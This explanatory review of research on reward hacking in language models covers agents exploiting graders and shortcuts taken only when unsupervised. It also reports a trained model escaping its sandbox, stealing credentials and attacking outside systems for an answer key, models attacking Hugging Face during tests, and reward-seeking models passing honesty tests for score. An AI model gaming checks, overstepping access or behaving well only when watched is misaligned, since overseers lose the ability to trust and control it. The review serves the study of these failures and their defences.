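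One environment is a boat race much like CoastRunners. The agent is meant to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden reward near 0, where the best hidden score is about 50. A different, larger model that completed laps without this training earned a visible reward of 24, so the visible reward hardly distinguishes completing laps from stepping back and forth.

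In a second world, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, although the hidden reward penalises it every time. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao attribute both failures to poor exploration, because the models settled on the first rewarding behaviour they found. They tried finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and an entropy bonus, but none changed the outcome. Better exploration could not fully close the gap between the two rewards in the second world, because even a perfect optimiser of the visible reward would take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

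A third world shows an ordinary training failure. The agent has to cross an island to reach a goal, and the visible reward is also the true one. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, because this ended the episode quickly and avoided further step penalties. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, so better optimisation would have helped. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal reliably.

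### Do abler models hack more?

Published comparisons disagree on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero lists three that look at capability directly. ImpossibleBench gives models coding tests that no honest solution can pass, so any pass is a hack. More capable models hacked more on these tests, except among Claude models. Cursor's review of coding benchmarks also found more hacking by more capable models, except among GPT models. SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, found that more capable models hacked less.

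The choice of tasks could explain part of the conflict. Extra skill can only help a model find a hack when the task is impossible, but when an honest solution exists, it can also help the model solve the problem, which reduces the hack's advantage. In the bandit example, raising the honest success rate from 5% to 95% cut that advantage from 0.95 to 0.05. But developers also give more capable models harder tasks, and even models that had not hacked at all did so on Thaman's hard versions.

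How often a model hacks depends on its training as well as its ability. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often on Thaman's standard tasks, but Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked, while o3 did so in 11.8% of cases. UK AISI similarly concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating, as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Gray Swan's low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models also show that more capable models do not necessarily hack more. However, its table covers only 25 scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol had METR's highest rate only months earlier.

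### What else a model learns from hacking

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. It was first described in models trained with supervised learning to write insecure code. Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking has the same effect.

In a 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about some reward hacks, through invented documents or the prompt, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. They reported that once the model began to hack, its misconduct rose on all six of their evaluations, which covered behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

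Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at UK AISI in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming-contest problems with three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents about the hacks. Models given the prompt reliably learned to hack despite the request. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

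Wider misconduct was inconsistent. The Olmo models that had learned from documents had average misconduct rates of 5.7% to 12.8% across the six evaluations. In the model with the highest rate, 10.8 of the 12.8 points came from one test of whether it would frame a colleague. That model failed the test 65% of the time, while a second run with a different seed failed it 39% of the time. The documents alone increased misconduct in two of the four models, before any reinforcement learning.

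In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments without giving them any advance knowledge of the hacks. Both models discovered hacks on their own and also hacked more often in new environments. Both scored about zero on MacDiarmid's six misalignment evaluations, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed before this training as well.

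| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS |
| Environments | Production coding tasks | Contest problems with three loopholes | Varied coding tasks with many loopholes |
| Advance knowledge of hacks | Documents or prompt | Documents, prompt or both | None |
| Wider misconduct | On all six evaluations | Some, varying by model and run | Almost none |

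The choice of model probably does not explain Yudelson and Ivanov's result, because both of their models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples. They suggest that the variety of hacks may have taught the models separate tricks. Advance documents, by contrast, may present reward hacking as a single trait of a bad character. Documents that discuss hacking without demonstrating it can make a model hack either more or less, as Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*.

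Yudelson and Ivanov also say that their training may have been too weak, since their models often tried one exploit in a new environment and then stopped trying. Separating these explanations would require training the same model in the same environments with and without advance knowledge.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a more severe case, in which it had trained a large model, of the same class as its Opus models, on 80 production environments with known loopholes. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The model never made such attacks before this training. But the trained model appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader, and Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself.

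Yudelson and Ivanov also saw changes mainly where the models could see or guess how to earn a reward, but the two results differ in how far the models went to get it. In both, the models seem to have learned to pursue scores more than they learned a general tendency to cause harm. The danger is that ordinary conversations would not reveal such a model. Real agents have gone to similar lengths. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to do better on their tests.

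### Does the model follow its grader?

Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking. A model can learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about how it is rewarded. A reward-seeking model chooses its actions based on what it predicts the grader will reward, so it behaves well whenever it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a test for this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. The first copy's documents stated that graders reward one coding style while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different one. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The grader gap is

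rate of the first style in copy 1 − rate of the first style in copy 2

If copy 1 uses the first style 80% of the time and copy 2 uses it 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points, which indicates that the model tends to follow its grader. If it followed the other authority, the gap would be negative. A single copy would not be enough, since a model might use the first style just because the documents mentioned it often.

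Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive checkpoints of o3 during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap grew over training. The gaps between the other authorities stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same method worked for testing honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what the model believed the grader rewarded.

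Researchers checked the measure on models that others had trained to hack. For a hacking version of GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The change was much smaller for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack less strongly. The test shows that reward-seeking grew in one training run, and the size of the gap may depend on how convincing the invented documents are. Reward-seeking also casts doubt on ordinary alignment tests, because a reward-seeking model that recognises a test of honesty can pass it just to get a good score.

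### Sturdier environments

The most direct remedy is to make hacks fail. Thaman tightened the benchmark's environments by limiting access to files, protecting the grading code, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while success stayed about the same (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Protecting the grading process helped most, followed by limiting file access, and combining the two worked much better than either alone.

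*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. Its graders rebuild the program from source and run it under an account that cannot read the expected results or write the reward. If the build fails or some tests do not run, the agent receives zero reward, so it gains nothing by stopping the tests. During development, the designers also tried to fool their own graders with fake solutions.

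Such defences remove only the loopholes that someone has thought of. Yudelson and Ivanov's team designed one training environment so that no single hack would work on every task, but both models found one that did. Blocking hacks also does not remove a model's tendency to hack, as Gui's sealed tests show. It is still worthwhile during training, because training does not reinforce a hack that earns no reward.

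### Telling the model not to hack, or that it may

Instructions against hacking have had mixed results. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt.

| Added instruction | Attempts with hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because medical researchers will use the result | 70% |

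These rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per instruction, so the differences may be due to chance. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, telling models not to use specific exploits made gaming substantially rarer but did not eliminate it. Letting the model give up on a task it could not complete had a similar effect.

Instructions not to hack are even less effective during training, because hacking still earns reward. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov told their models never to hack under any circumstances. The hacking rate dropped but soon rose again.

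In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. A hack then follows instructions, whereas if hacking were prohibited, training would reward the model for disobeying. The aim is to keep the model from learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced wider misconduct, as did preventing the hacks and using more varied safety training. Standard training on human feedback was less effective because it removed the misconduct from ordinary chats but not from more complex tasks.

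Inoculation prompting does not stop the model from hacking during training, and nobody fully understands why it helps. Yudelson and Ivanov's prohibition produced no wider misconduct, which is evidence against rewarded disobedience being the main cause, though hacking may simply not spread in their set-up. Rogero also reports that the method has gaps and that its developers recommend it only alongside other defences. A model that learns to hack with permission may also hack without it, much as OpenAI's goblins spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt.
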